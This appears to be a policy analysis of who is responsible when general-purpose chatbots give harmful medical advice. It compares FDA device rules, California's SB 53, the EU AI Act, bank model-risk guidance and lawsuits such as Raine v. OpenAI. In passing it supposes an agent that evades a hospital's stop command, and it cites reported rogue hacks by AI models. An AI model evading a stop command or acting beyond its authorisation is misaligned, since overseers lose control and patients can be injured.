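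Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 outputs of the same version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would include no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as harmful, or looked at different kinds of output. A clinic that relied only on its own check would have recorded a harm rate close to zero in its hazard log.

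GPT-4o is now several generations old. A newer model might give better advice, but officers would not necessarily be more willing to follow it. Penda already had good digital records and a strong quality programme when it introduced the assistant. A clinic without them might gain more from the assistant, or might fail to get its staff to use it.

### Cases without a denominator

Penda's incident reports for the 2025 comparison show why single cases are hard to interpret. Staff filed 12 safety reports in ten weeks, and two concerned patients who died. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinical officer did not have the assistant. The software ran silently in the background and raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs. The other patient was a baby with low oxygen, whose officer did have the assistant. It recommended giving oxygen, but in those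 early weeks the alerts did not always display properly, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

A single death doesn't give a rate, so the first doesn't prove that clinics need the assistant, nor does the second prove that it doesn't work. The seven reports in the AI group and five in the other group are also far too few to compare.

The suicides that Ostermann and colleagues cite among people who used chatbots for mental health show that something can go badly wrong and deserves investigation, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how many people in similar distress used a chatbot, and how many of them would have died without one. Counts of reported deaths probably understate harm, since families may not know about the conversations, but they can also include deaths that would have happened anyway.

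ECRI (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates medical hazards, announced in August that it was expanding its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate reports of AI errors. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, calls the lack of such reports a critical gap in clinical data. In November, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker said the organisation would work with the FDA to track AI devices in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). He advised hospitals that buy such devices to work out how they would notice a malfunction and who would have the authority to switch the device off.

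These warnings are sensible for hospitals, but a network that depends on reports from health systems will probably receive little information about someone who asked a chatbot about chest pain and stayed at home. Even if that person later arrives by ambulance, the emergency team may never ask what the chatbot said.

### Which system would have found these problems?

Outside researchers found the problems with ChatGPT Health after its release. The table shows when device rules and clinical governance could have revealed each of the main problems if they had covered the product and people had followed them properly.

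| Problem | Device rules | Clinical governance |
|---|---|---|
| People leave out symptoms or overlook good advice | Before release, by testing with users | Never, for use at home |
| ChatGPT Health underestimates severe asthma | Before release, if the test cases include it | Only afterwards, if a patient mentions the advice |
| The crisis banner fails to appear | Before release, by verifying the safeguard | Never, for use at home |
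| Chatbots misread heart tracings | Before release, by testing on known cases | Before use in a hospital; never at home |
| Harmful advice enters a clinic's notes | Partly before release; the rate only afterwards | Only afterwards, by auditing notes |
| Fewer errors bring no clear gain for patients | Probably only afterwards | Only afterwards, with a large trial |

The frontier safety frameworks would not have revealed any of them, because they have no threshold for medical errors. The labs' ordinary product tests could have found some. But if OpenAI tested the January model as it later tested GPT-6 Astra, without the product's additional safeguards, those tests could not have shown whether the banner worked. A better check need not have taken long, since Ramaswamy and colleagues collected all 960 of their main answers in three days.

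Medical device rules may not apply to these tools. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit, and the FDA does not appear to treat ChatGPT as a device. Even when the FDA reviews a product, it may not ask for evidence about patients' health. For example, it cleared UpDoc without clinical testing.

Effects on patients are the hardest to detect before release. The Kenyan researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions, and decided not to extend their trial. OpenAI says ChatGPT answers health questions from 300 million people a week, or about 100,000 every three and a half minutes, but the company does not routinely learn which of them were later admitted to hospital.

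## Which uses have no owner?

For several common uses of general-purpose models, one party has the duty to deal with a harm and another has the power to do so, so no one fully owns the harm. Nobody is required to connect the conversations that labs hold with the patients that hospitals treat. The table covers six of these uses under medical rules and the frontier frameworks, but not the EU AI Act or lawsuits.

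| Use | Who must look for harm | Who can fix it | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks a general chatbot | Nobody in particular | The lab | Unsettled; the lab's terms leave it to the user |
| A patient uses a health-branded chatbot | The app's maker, under device law | The maker; the lab, for the model | The maker, if a regulator can reach it |
| A doctor uses an unapproved chatbot | The doctor, one patient at a time | The lab, for the model; the employer, if it finds out | The doctor |
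| A hospital uses a tool that is not a device | In England, the tool's maker and the hospital; in the US, the hospital, mostly under voluntary guidance | The hospital, for how staff use it; the supplier, for the tool | The hospital and its clinicians |
| A hospital uses a cleared device built on another company's model | The device maker | The device maker; the lab, for the model | The device maker; the hospital, for how staff use it |
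| An agent acts on medical records | The hospital; also the maker, if the agent is a device | The hospital, by limiting what the agent may do; the developer | Usually the hospital |

Of the three uses, only a patient's use of a general chatbot leaves nobody required to look for harm. A doctor who uses an unapproved chatbot has to answer for errors but can't measure or repair them. A cleared device comes closest to having a full owner, because its maker has to look for harm and answer for it, and can repair everything except the model.

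### When the maker disclaims the use

A manufacturer has to consider foreseeable misuse only once its product counts as a medical device. A disclaimer may therefore excuse the maker of a general assistant from looking for medical hazards at all, even though the same disclaimer would not excuse the maker of Heart Helper, the hypothetical symptom app, from considering a particular hazard.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. It does not require them to study what people do with a model outside its intended uses.

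The FDA's August discussion paper considers rating generative devices on two scales, one for whether the software informs people, directs them or acts for them, and one for how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to a law firm's summary, Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive, and that an answer can be directive without words like "should". "It's probably a pulled muscle, so rest and see how it feels tomorrow" would rate high on both scales. But the scales would apply only to software that already meets the definition of a device, so they would not cover general-purpose assistants.

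With health-branded chatbots, the duty often exists but is hard to enforce. Health Tracker's "AI Doctor" suggested jet lag to a tester with signs of a possible blood clot, and the company behind the app is in Hong Kong. Freyer and colleagues report that the app was among the top 50 free health and fitness apps in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland on several dates in 2023 and 2024. They argue that app stores have a legal duty to stop supplying unsafe medical apps. A store could probably remove this app faster than a European regulator could penalise its maker, but the store could not improve the app's answers.

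### When every part works and the patient is still harmed

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' messages for its clinics. On Friday evening a patient writes that his chest feels tight on the stairs. The tool summarises the message accurately and files it in the clinic's inbox, as its supplier intended. Before the hospital bought the tool, a receptionist read messages as they came in and would have phoned him, but now nobody opens the inbox until Monday.

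The model made no mistake, so a better model would not have helped this patient. If the hospital had compared the summaries with the original messages, it would have found the summaries excellent. In shadow deployment, a test the FDA discusses for devices, a tool runs alongside normal care without affecting it. That could easily miss this problem too, since the receptionist would still be reading the messages during the trial. The hospital has the duty and the power to prevent this harm, but it has to examine every step from message to phone call.

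Agents make this kind of failure harder to trace. Suppose an agent updates medication lists from hospital letters. It marks a patient's blood thinner as finished because the letter gives a stop date, but the cardiologist later extended the treatment. The pharmacy's software then automatically cancels the next refill. The agent's developer may never hear about it, and the pharmacy's software supplier can fairly reply that its product followed the list.

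It is also unclear whether the FDA would regulate such an agent. Hall Render reports that agents for clinical documentation or workflow may fall outside the agency's authority, while one that takes clinically significant action could fall within it. Here, a single edit both updates a list, which sounds like documentation, and stops a blood thinner, which is clinically significant. The hospital could have a pharmacist approve the agent's proposed changes, but the review would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

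### When the supplier changes the model

A change that makes a lab's model safer for its own users can make it more dangerous in another company's product. Suppose the lab trains the model to refuse more questions about drug quantities, to make it harder for people in distress to plan an overdose. Another company uses the same model in a cleared app that checks medicines. After the update, the app stops warning people when two of their cold remedies both contain paracetamol. The lab's tests show an improvement, which may well be real for the lab's own assistant.

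The device maker has to find this failure and is responsible for it, but only the lab can undo the change. According to Hall Render, refusals, content policies and the format of answers all come partly from the supplier's model. The confidential file that the FDA has suggested labs could submit might include commitments about updates. It would give the FDA more information, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use or give the lab a duty to the device's patients. The device maker would remain responsible for the finished product.

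A hospital using a tool that is not a medical device depends on the lab in the same way, often without a contract between them. A doctor using a personal account might not notice a change.

### When the harm is spread across many users

In the earlier calculation, Heart Helper without its safeguard caused 20 serious harms a month, or 240 a year. Each happened to one person after one conversation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so the 240 harms can't be added together to reach that threshold.

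| | Heart Helper | A general assistant with 100 times as many symptom conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Serious harms a month | 20 | 2,000 |
| Serious harms a year | 240 | 24,000 |
| People harmed in the largest single incident | 1 | 1 |
| More than 50 in one incident? | No | No |

A thousandfold increase in the total would not change the last two rows. Applying OpenAI's single-incident threshold would give the same result, even if all of these people died.

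If regulators treated all harms with the same cause as one incident, Heart Helper would pass 50 harms in its third month and the general assistant would do so within a day. Even then, California's list of conduct would not include mistaken advice.

This arithmetic shows that separate harms, however many, cannot add up to cross a threshold set for a single incident. The rates are invented, so they are not evidence that the harm is happening. The calculation also leaves open whether the app causes more harm than it prevents.

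It also doesn't prove that the threshold is a mistake. In recent years, close to 40,000 people a year have died on American roads, nearly all in crashes that killed one or two people. Investigating each crash as thoroughly as the loss of an airliner would make little sense. But a federal agency counts the deaths, so people know whether the total is rising.

Hospitals would have trouble noticing the pattern. If all 240 patients were American and spread evenly over roughly 5,000 emergency departments, each department would see one about every 21 years. The general assistant's 24,000 patients would come to about five per department a year, among many others who had delayed coming in for other reasons. To find the harm, someone would have to combine cases from many hospitals or start from the conversations.

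### Where would a report of bad advice go?

Suppose a general chatbot tells the person with chest pain to rest. The next morning an ambulance takes them to hospital with lasting heart damage, and they show a nurse the conversation. There are three official routes for reporting harm of this general kind.

| Route | Who reports | What they report | Would it cover this advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device adverse events, in the US | Makers and hospitals must; patients may | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to | No duty, because the FDA does not treat the chatbot as a device |
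| Critical safety incidents, in California | Frontier developers must; the public may | Catastrophic harm, and some cases of model theft, loss of control and deception | No |
| Hospital incident systems | Staff | Events that harmed patients in care, or could have | Probably not, because the advice came before the care |

If Heart Helper had given the same advice, its maker would generally have had 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that the app might have contributed to a serious injury. The lab has no such deadline for its general assistant, even if both products use the same model. The patient or the nurse could still send the FDA a voluntary report. One report would probably lead to nothing, though many might help the agency argue that the lab knew how people used its product.

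Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer loses control of a frontier model, one resulting injury is enough to make the incident reportable, and the 50-victim threshold does not apply. A developer might have to report an agent that evaded a hospital's stop command and injured a single patient, but would not have to report 24,000 injuries from wrong answers.

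The patient could use the public portal that California's Office of Emergency Services runs and describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The report would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which it does not. According to the text in AGORA, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, is narrow even in its coverage of the dangers that led to it. Governor Newsom signed it after vetoing a broader bill, and it did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

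Newer state laws won't necessarily help the patient. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI.

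A conscientious nurse might still record the case in the hospital's own system, but those systems exist mainly to improve the hospital's care. The hospital did nothing wrong here, so it would have nothing to fix, and it would probably have no contact at the lab.

The most useful place to report bad advice about chest pain is probably the lab itself. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them. OpenAI lists support tickets, reporting forms and press enquiries among the ways it can learn of a possible safety incident. Staff then assess whether an incident occurred and how severe it was, investigate the cause, and check whether the company has a legal duty to report it. For the chest pain advice, the company would probably find no such duty under the frontier laws. It might correct the fault without telling any regulator, any hospital or any competitor with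 the same fault.

### Do banks have the same gap?

Banks have used models for decades, for instance to decide who gets a loan. In April 2026 three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes what a careful bank does. The bank first states clearly what the model is for, generally validates it before first use, and then compares its outputs with what happened. Independent experts challenge the work and have enough standing to force changes. The bank also checks models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

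Some of this is missing when patients use general chatbots, especially the comparison with real outcomes. The guidance also advises banks to assess risk "both individually and in aggregate", including the chance that several models share a mistaken assumption. A bank that followed this advice would add up small errors instead of waiting for one large loss.

But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to work out suitable controls for them through their ordinary risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about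 banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

By June, bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can initiate payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the agent that edits medication lists would need closer control than a more advanced model that only summarises them.

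Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists suggestions that banks name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and that they monitor both average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm. A hospital could copy both ideas. The suggestions are only considerations for examiners, however, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

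So the gap also exists in finance, but customers have some protection when they use a bank's own chatbot. If it misleads them about a mortgage, they know whom to complain to, and an examiner can ask the bank how it tested the chatbot. Someone who asks a general chatbot whether to cash in a pension has no bank to complain to and no examiner to look into the advice. In both fields, protection is weakest when people use the model directly, without a deployer. Financial harm is at least easier to put right than a permanent injury such as dead heart muscle, because a bank can refund money.

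### Does every use need an owner?

Some of these uses may not need an owner. Nobody tracks what happens to readers of a medical encyclopedia, and search engines have returned pages about chest pain for decades without a hazard log. American courts have largely accepted this for books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the guide's accuracy.

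Giving these uses an owner would also have drawbacks. Freyer and colleagues describe a "progress-first" side of the debate, whose supporters argue that current device rules slow innovation unacceptably, raise developers' costs and put them at a disadvantage to competitors in less regulated countries.

The experiment by Bean and colleagues somewhat supports this view, because people with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one. If the results are the same, it isn't clear why a chatbot needs an owner but a search engine doesn't.

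The comparison is most convincing for general information. Someone who looks up heart attacks still has to decide whether the page applies to their own pain. A chatbot that answers "Should I go to hospital?" makes that decision for them. The court in the mushroom case drew a related distinction between the guide and aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. Advice to a particular person to stay at home seems closer to the chart than to the encyclopedia.

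A publisher also has little power over a book after selling it. It doesn't know which page misled a reader and can't correct the copies it has sold. A lab can search the conversations it keeps for dangerous answers and change how the model responds to everyone, so the publisher's excuse is much weaker for a lab.

Many health conversations still need no owner, since most of those in the Rutgers sample were not questions about a symptom or condition. An explanation of what cholesterol is, for example, needs no owner. The case for one is much stronger when a model's reply includes advice on how urgently someone needs care or what to do with their medicines. A lab could hardly investigate every such reply, but it could estimate how many emergencies per thousand its model misses.

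## Does the EU AI Act join the two systems?

The EU's AI Act is a good test of whether one law can connect medical safety with frontier safety, because it regulates both high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, and general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are established, so American labs that do this have to comply.

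### Four articles that link models to medical products

Under Article 6, a medical device that consists of AI, or uses it as a safety component, is high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. Under Rule 11, this includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including triaging emergency patients. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that puts it on the market under its own name, has to manage risks, check the data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. Khan and Saeed point out that device makers can fit much of this into processes that device law already requires.

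Article 25 covers organisations that change what a system is for. A hospital that officially adopts a general assistant to triage emergency patients becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties of a maker. The lab must then give the hospital technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it access for testing. Hospitals need this information, but the lab does not have to provide any of it if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. OpenAI's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, might be enough to meet that condition.

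Another paragraph of Article 25, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. A lab could presumably avoid this duty by refusing to supply medical companies.

Article 53 requires labs to give companies that build on their models documents describing the models' capabilities and limitations. The documents must at least cover the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy and the type and origin of its training data, but need not include its error rate on medical questions. Khan and Saeed warn that a device maker may have no contractual way to get even these documents, especially from a lab outside the EU. They advise buyers to make the documents a condition of purchase.

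Article 55 requires labs to test models with systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though a lab can contest this.

### Can harm to patients be a systemic risk?

The Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health", safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for instance through products that many companies build on one model.

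This definition is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk because it has no minimum number of deaths, no list of conduct and no requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The 24,000 separate harms a year in the earlier example could therefore count as an effect on public health.

| Part of the test | Help with a biological weapon | Wrong advice about chest pain, given to many people |
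|---|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities | Yes | Doubtful, because weaker models also give it |
| Significant impact, through reach or harm | Yes | Probably, if enough people are harmed |
| Can spread across the value chain | Yes | Yes |
| On the Code of Practice's compulsory list | Yes | No |

The first part of the definition is the main obstacle. A lab could argue that wrong advice about chest pain is not specific to advanced models, since weaker ones probably give more of it. One could reply that hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, and trust it about chest pain, only because it is so capable in general. But that is mostly an argument about the model's reach, which the definition treats separately. The lab's reading seems more natural, although the wording does not rule out the other one.

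The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out a procedure for applying the definition. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

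Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types, including risks to public health. The Code gives public mental health as an example, and lists hallucination, unreliable performance and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory should therefore at least consider wrong medical advice, but can conclude that the risk is not systemic. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework currently addresses only the four compulsory risks.

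If medical errors counted as a systemic risk under the Code, a lab that signed it would have to estimate the harm they cause and set a limit on it, much as a device maker does. The Code requires signatories to define in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and bars them from releasing a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable.

### Reporting a single death

The duty to report incidents is broader than the compulsory list of risks. The Act counts one person's death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident if an incident or malfunction of an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Under the Code, a lab has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health after learning that its model was involved.

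Suppose a chatbot tells a man in Lyon who is having a heart attack to rest, and he dies. If his family sends the conversation to the lab, Article 55 of the AI Act would probably require the lab to report the death to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. California's SB 53 would not require a report. The wording of Article 55 doesn't limit the reporting duty to incidents connected with systemic risks, though a lab might argue that the duty covers only those.

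However, the lab first has to find out about the death. The Code suggests ways to do this, such as following media reports and giving users a way to report incidents, but a family that never sees the conversation won't know to report it. The lab is also the first to judge whether the advice led to the death, which can be hard to tell if the man might have stayed at home anyway.

### What applies in December 2026

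So far, only the duties concerning models apply. Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Articles 6 and 25 belong to the rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these rules and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The later date generally applies to medical devices, which are in Annex I. The Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

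A device that triages emergency patients may be high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III. The Omnibus specifies that the device's maker follows the assessment procedure in device law, but not which date applies. As worded, the Annex III classification takes effect in December 2027, the earlier of the two dates, so a careful maker would prepare for that one.

Products already on sale may have even longer to comply. If a company sells the first copy of a hospital tool before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same tool without complying until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

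When a lab updates a model, someone will have to decide whether the update counts as a design change to the tools built on it. Khan and Saeed discuss a related rule, under which a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. They would apply it whenever retraining alters clinically relevant performance, even if the lab did the retraining and the device maker changed nothing. In their example of a triage assistant for patients, the maker returns to the last validated version until the reassessment is complete. That would work only if the lab still offered the old version.

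### The proposed revision of device law

The high-risk duties in their present form may never apply to medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would also amend the AI Act. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) says the revision is meant partly to respond better to technological developments and patients' needs. According to *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the proposal would exempt AI-based devices from most of the Act's requirements by moving them from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Omnibus has already put machinery.

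The Omnibus left devices in Section A after a dispute between the EU institutions. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, reports that the Parliament wanted to include the AI requirements in sector laws, but that the Council preferred parallel requirements and prevailed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects efforts to resolve the overlap to take place mainly in the revision of the device rules.

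The revision is not yet law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December. That position largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The member states have also settled on a general approach, which the industry association Pharma Deutschland partly welcomes in *MDR-Reform*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and devices remain in Section A until it takes effect.

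Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that moving devices out of the Act's core rules would delay safeguards and create a dangerous gap. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Some of its members certify devices, so they have a commercial interest in independent checks. Device makers can reasonably reply that device law already requires them to manage risk, and that doing similar paperwork twice would not make patients safer.

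That reply leaves out the labs' duties to device makers. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 25 is not one of them. The move would therefore remove the labs' duty under Article 25 to agree in writing on the help that a device maker needs, unless the revised device law adds an equivalent. Article 53 would still apply, but it requires much less. Device makers could find it harder to get information from their most important supplier, even though the reform is meant to make compliance easier for them.

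RAPS reports that the Commission also wants to change Rule 11 so that software with limited impact on patients does not end up in a higher class. Any software that moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would also stop being high-risk under Article 6's rule for products.

### The chest-pain case under the Act

Suppose a company uses a lab's general-purpose model to build a tool for assessing chest pain and sells it to hospitals, while the lab offers its own general chatbot to the public. The table lists the main duties for each product, assuming that the chatbot has no medical purpose in law and that the tool is an ordinary high-risk device under the current timetable.

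| Duty under the Act | General chatbot, used at home | Hospital tool built on the same model | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's systemic risks | The lab | The lab | August 2025 |
| Report serious incidents involving the model | The lab | The lab | August 2025 |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Not relevant | The lab | August 2025 |
| Manage the risks to patients | Nobody | The tool's maker | August 2028 |
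| Agree on the supplier's help in writing | Not relevant | The lab and the tool's maker | August 2028 |
| Oversee the system in use | Nobody | The hospital | August 2028 |

The tool's maker already has to manage risks under device law, so patients have some protection during the delay. From 2028 the hospital will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell the maker if the tool appears dangerous. The lab will have to support the maker but will still not have to measure how often its model misses heart attacks.

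Like EU device law, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states. A general chatbot that falls outside device law because of its maker's statements will therefore usually fall outside the Act's high-risk rules too. Khan and Saeed argue that authorities should instead consider a system's actual influence on clinical decisions, if it uses an individual patient's data and its influence is reasonably foreseeable in the intended deployment. That could cover a chatbot assessing someone's chest pain, but the maker's statements would still matter somewhat because the test refers to the "intended deployment".

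The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company makes both the chatbot and its model. The Office can demand information and inspect premises, but only to enforce the Act's duties, none of which sets a limit on missed emergencies. The person asking about chest pain at home has no duties under the Act, because it does not treat private individuals as deployers. A doctor who uses a personal account at work is probably a deployer, but the detailed duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems.

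The EU's Digital Services Act could partly fill this gap. If the Commission designates a chatbot as a very large online search engine or platform, the company has to assess risks to public health and to users' physical and mental well-being at least once a year, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office would start from these assessments when it examined the chatbot. The company could still choose how to measure harm to the public and how much of it to accept. Without that designation, EU law doesn't clearly require anyone to find out how often a general chatbot tells people with heart attacks to stay at home.

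## Do courts and consumer law fill the gap?

Someone injured after a chatbot wrongly told them to stay at home can sue, even if no regulator supervises the chatbot. If courts make labs pay for such injuries, labs will have a reason to look for dangerous answers even where no rule requires it. American law offers four main routes.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Main difficulty when the advice came from a chatbot |
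|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused the injury | Courts have not settled whether a lab owes its users this duty |
| Product liability | A product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the injury | The chatbot may not be a "product", and a safer design may be hard to identify |
| Malpractice | A health professional treating the patient fell below professional standards and so caused the injury | A lab is not a health professional |
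| Consumer protection | The company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them | The company may have made no such claim |

Product liability attracts claimants because they generally don't have to prove that the company was careless. Malpractice claims are more useful against doctors, who still owe patients a duty of care when they consult a model. A hospital that compensates a patient might try to recover the money from the lab, but their contract may limit the amount, as OpenAI's 2024 healthcare addendum did.

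### Why causation is hard to prove

For the first three routes, the claimant usually has to show that the injury would probably not have happened without the bad advice. In a chest pain case, that means showing that the patient would have gone to hospital sooner and that earlier treatment would have prevented the damage. A saved conversation is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of what the patient would have done without its advice. The lab could argue that the patient left out symptoms or would have waited anyway. It could also cite the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which chatbots did not help people choose the right service.

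A company could injure many people and still win every case. Without its safeguard, the hypothetical app Heart Helper caused 20 serious harms a month by delaying care. Suppose that in one month another 30 people who stayed at home on its advice suffered the same damage, but would have suffered it even with prompt treatment. If doctors cannot tell the two groups apart, there is a 40% chance for each of the 50 patients that the advice caused the damage. All 50 would lose because none could show that the advice probably caused their damage.

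If only 10 people would have suffered the damage anyway, the chance that the app caused any one person's damage rises to 20 in 30, or 67%. All 30 could then win their cases, including the 10 whom the app did not harm. Some American states avoid this all-or-nothing result in malpractice cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery, but it is unclear whether their courts would do the same for software.

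### Raine and the cases that followed

In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling his parents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI used technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was feasible.

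OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. Even if both claims are true, other messages could have made things worse. The court has not yet decided the issue.

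In February 2026 a California court coordinated Raine with 11 other cases against OpenAI so that one judge could handle their shared questions. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most of the cases journalists have described concern suicide, delusions or other psychological harm. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon blames conversations about philosophy that convinced his son he was bound to suffer.

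Two newer cases are about medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. His case is very similar to that of the person with chest pain. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

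Both complaints accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. If a court agreed, it might judge the chatbot's answers by a professional standard, which would make carelessness easier to prove. In reply to Winters, OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

Claimants have won some early rulings, though none decided whether a chatbot caused an injury. The most important came in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over her son's suicide after he used the Character.AI app. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed because they concerned specific design features (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge was also not prepared to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The parties announced a settlement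 in January 2026, before a trial.

Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. In California filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", which could take it outside product liability if the judge agrees. In a separate suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, and it has also raised the First Amendment. AI companies may also rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for publishing other people's content. That defence looks weaker for chatbots than for social media, because a chatbot generates its own answers.

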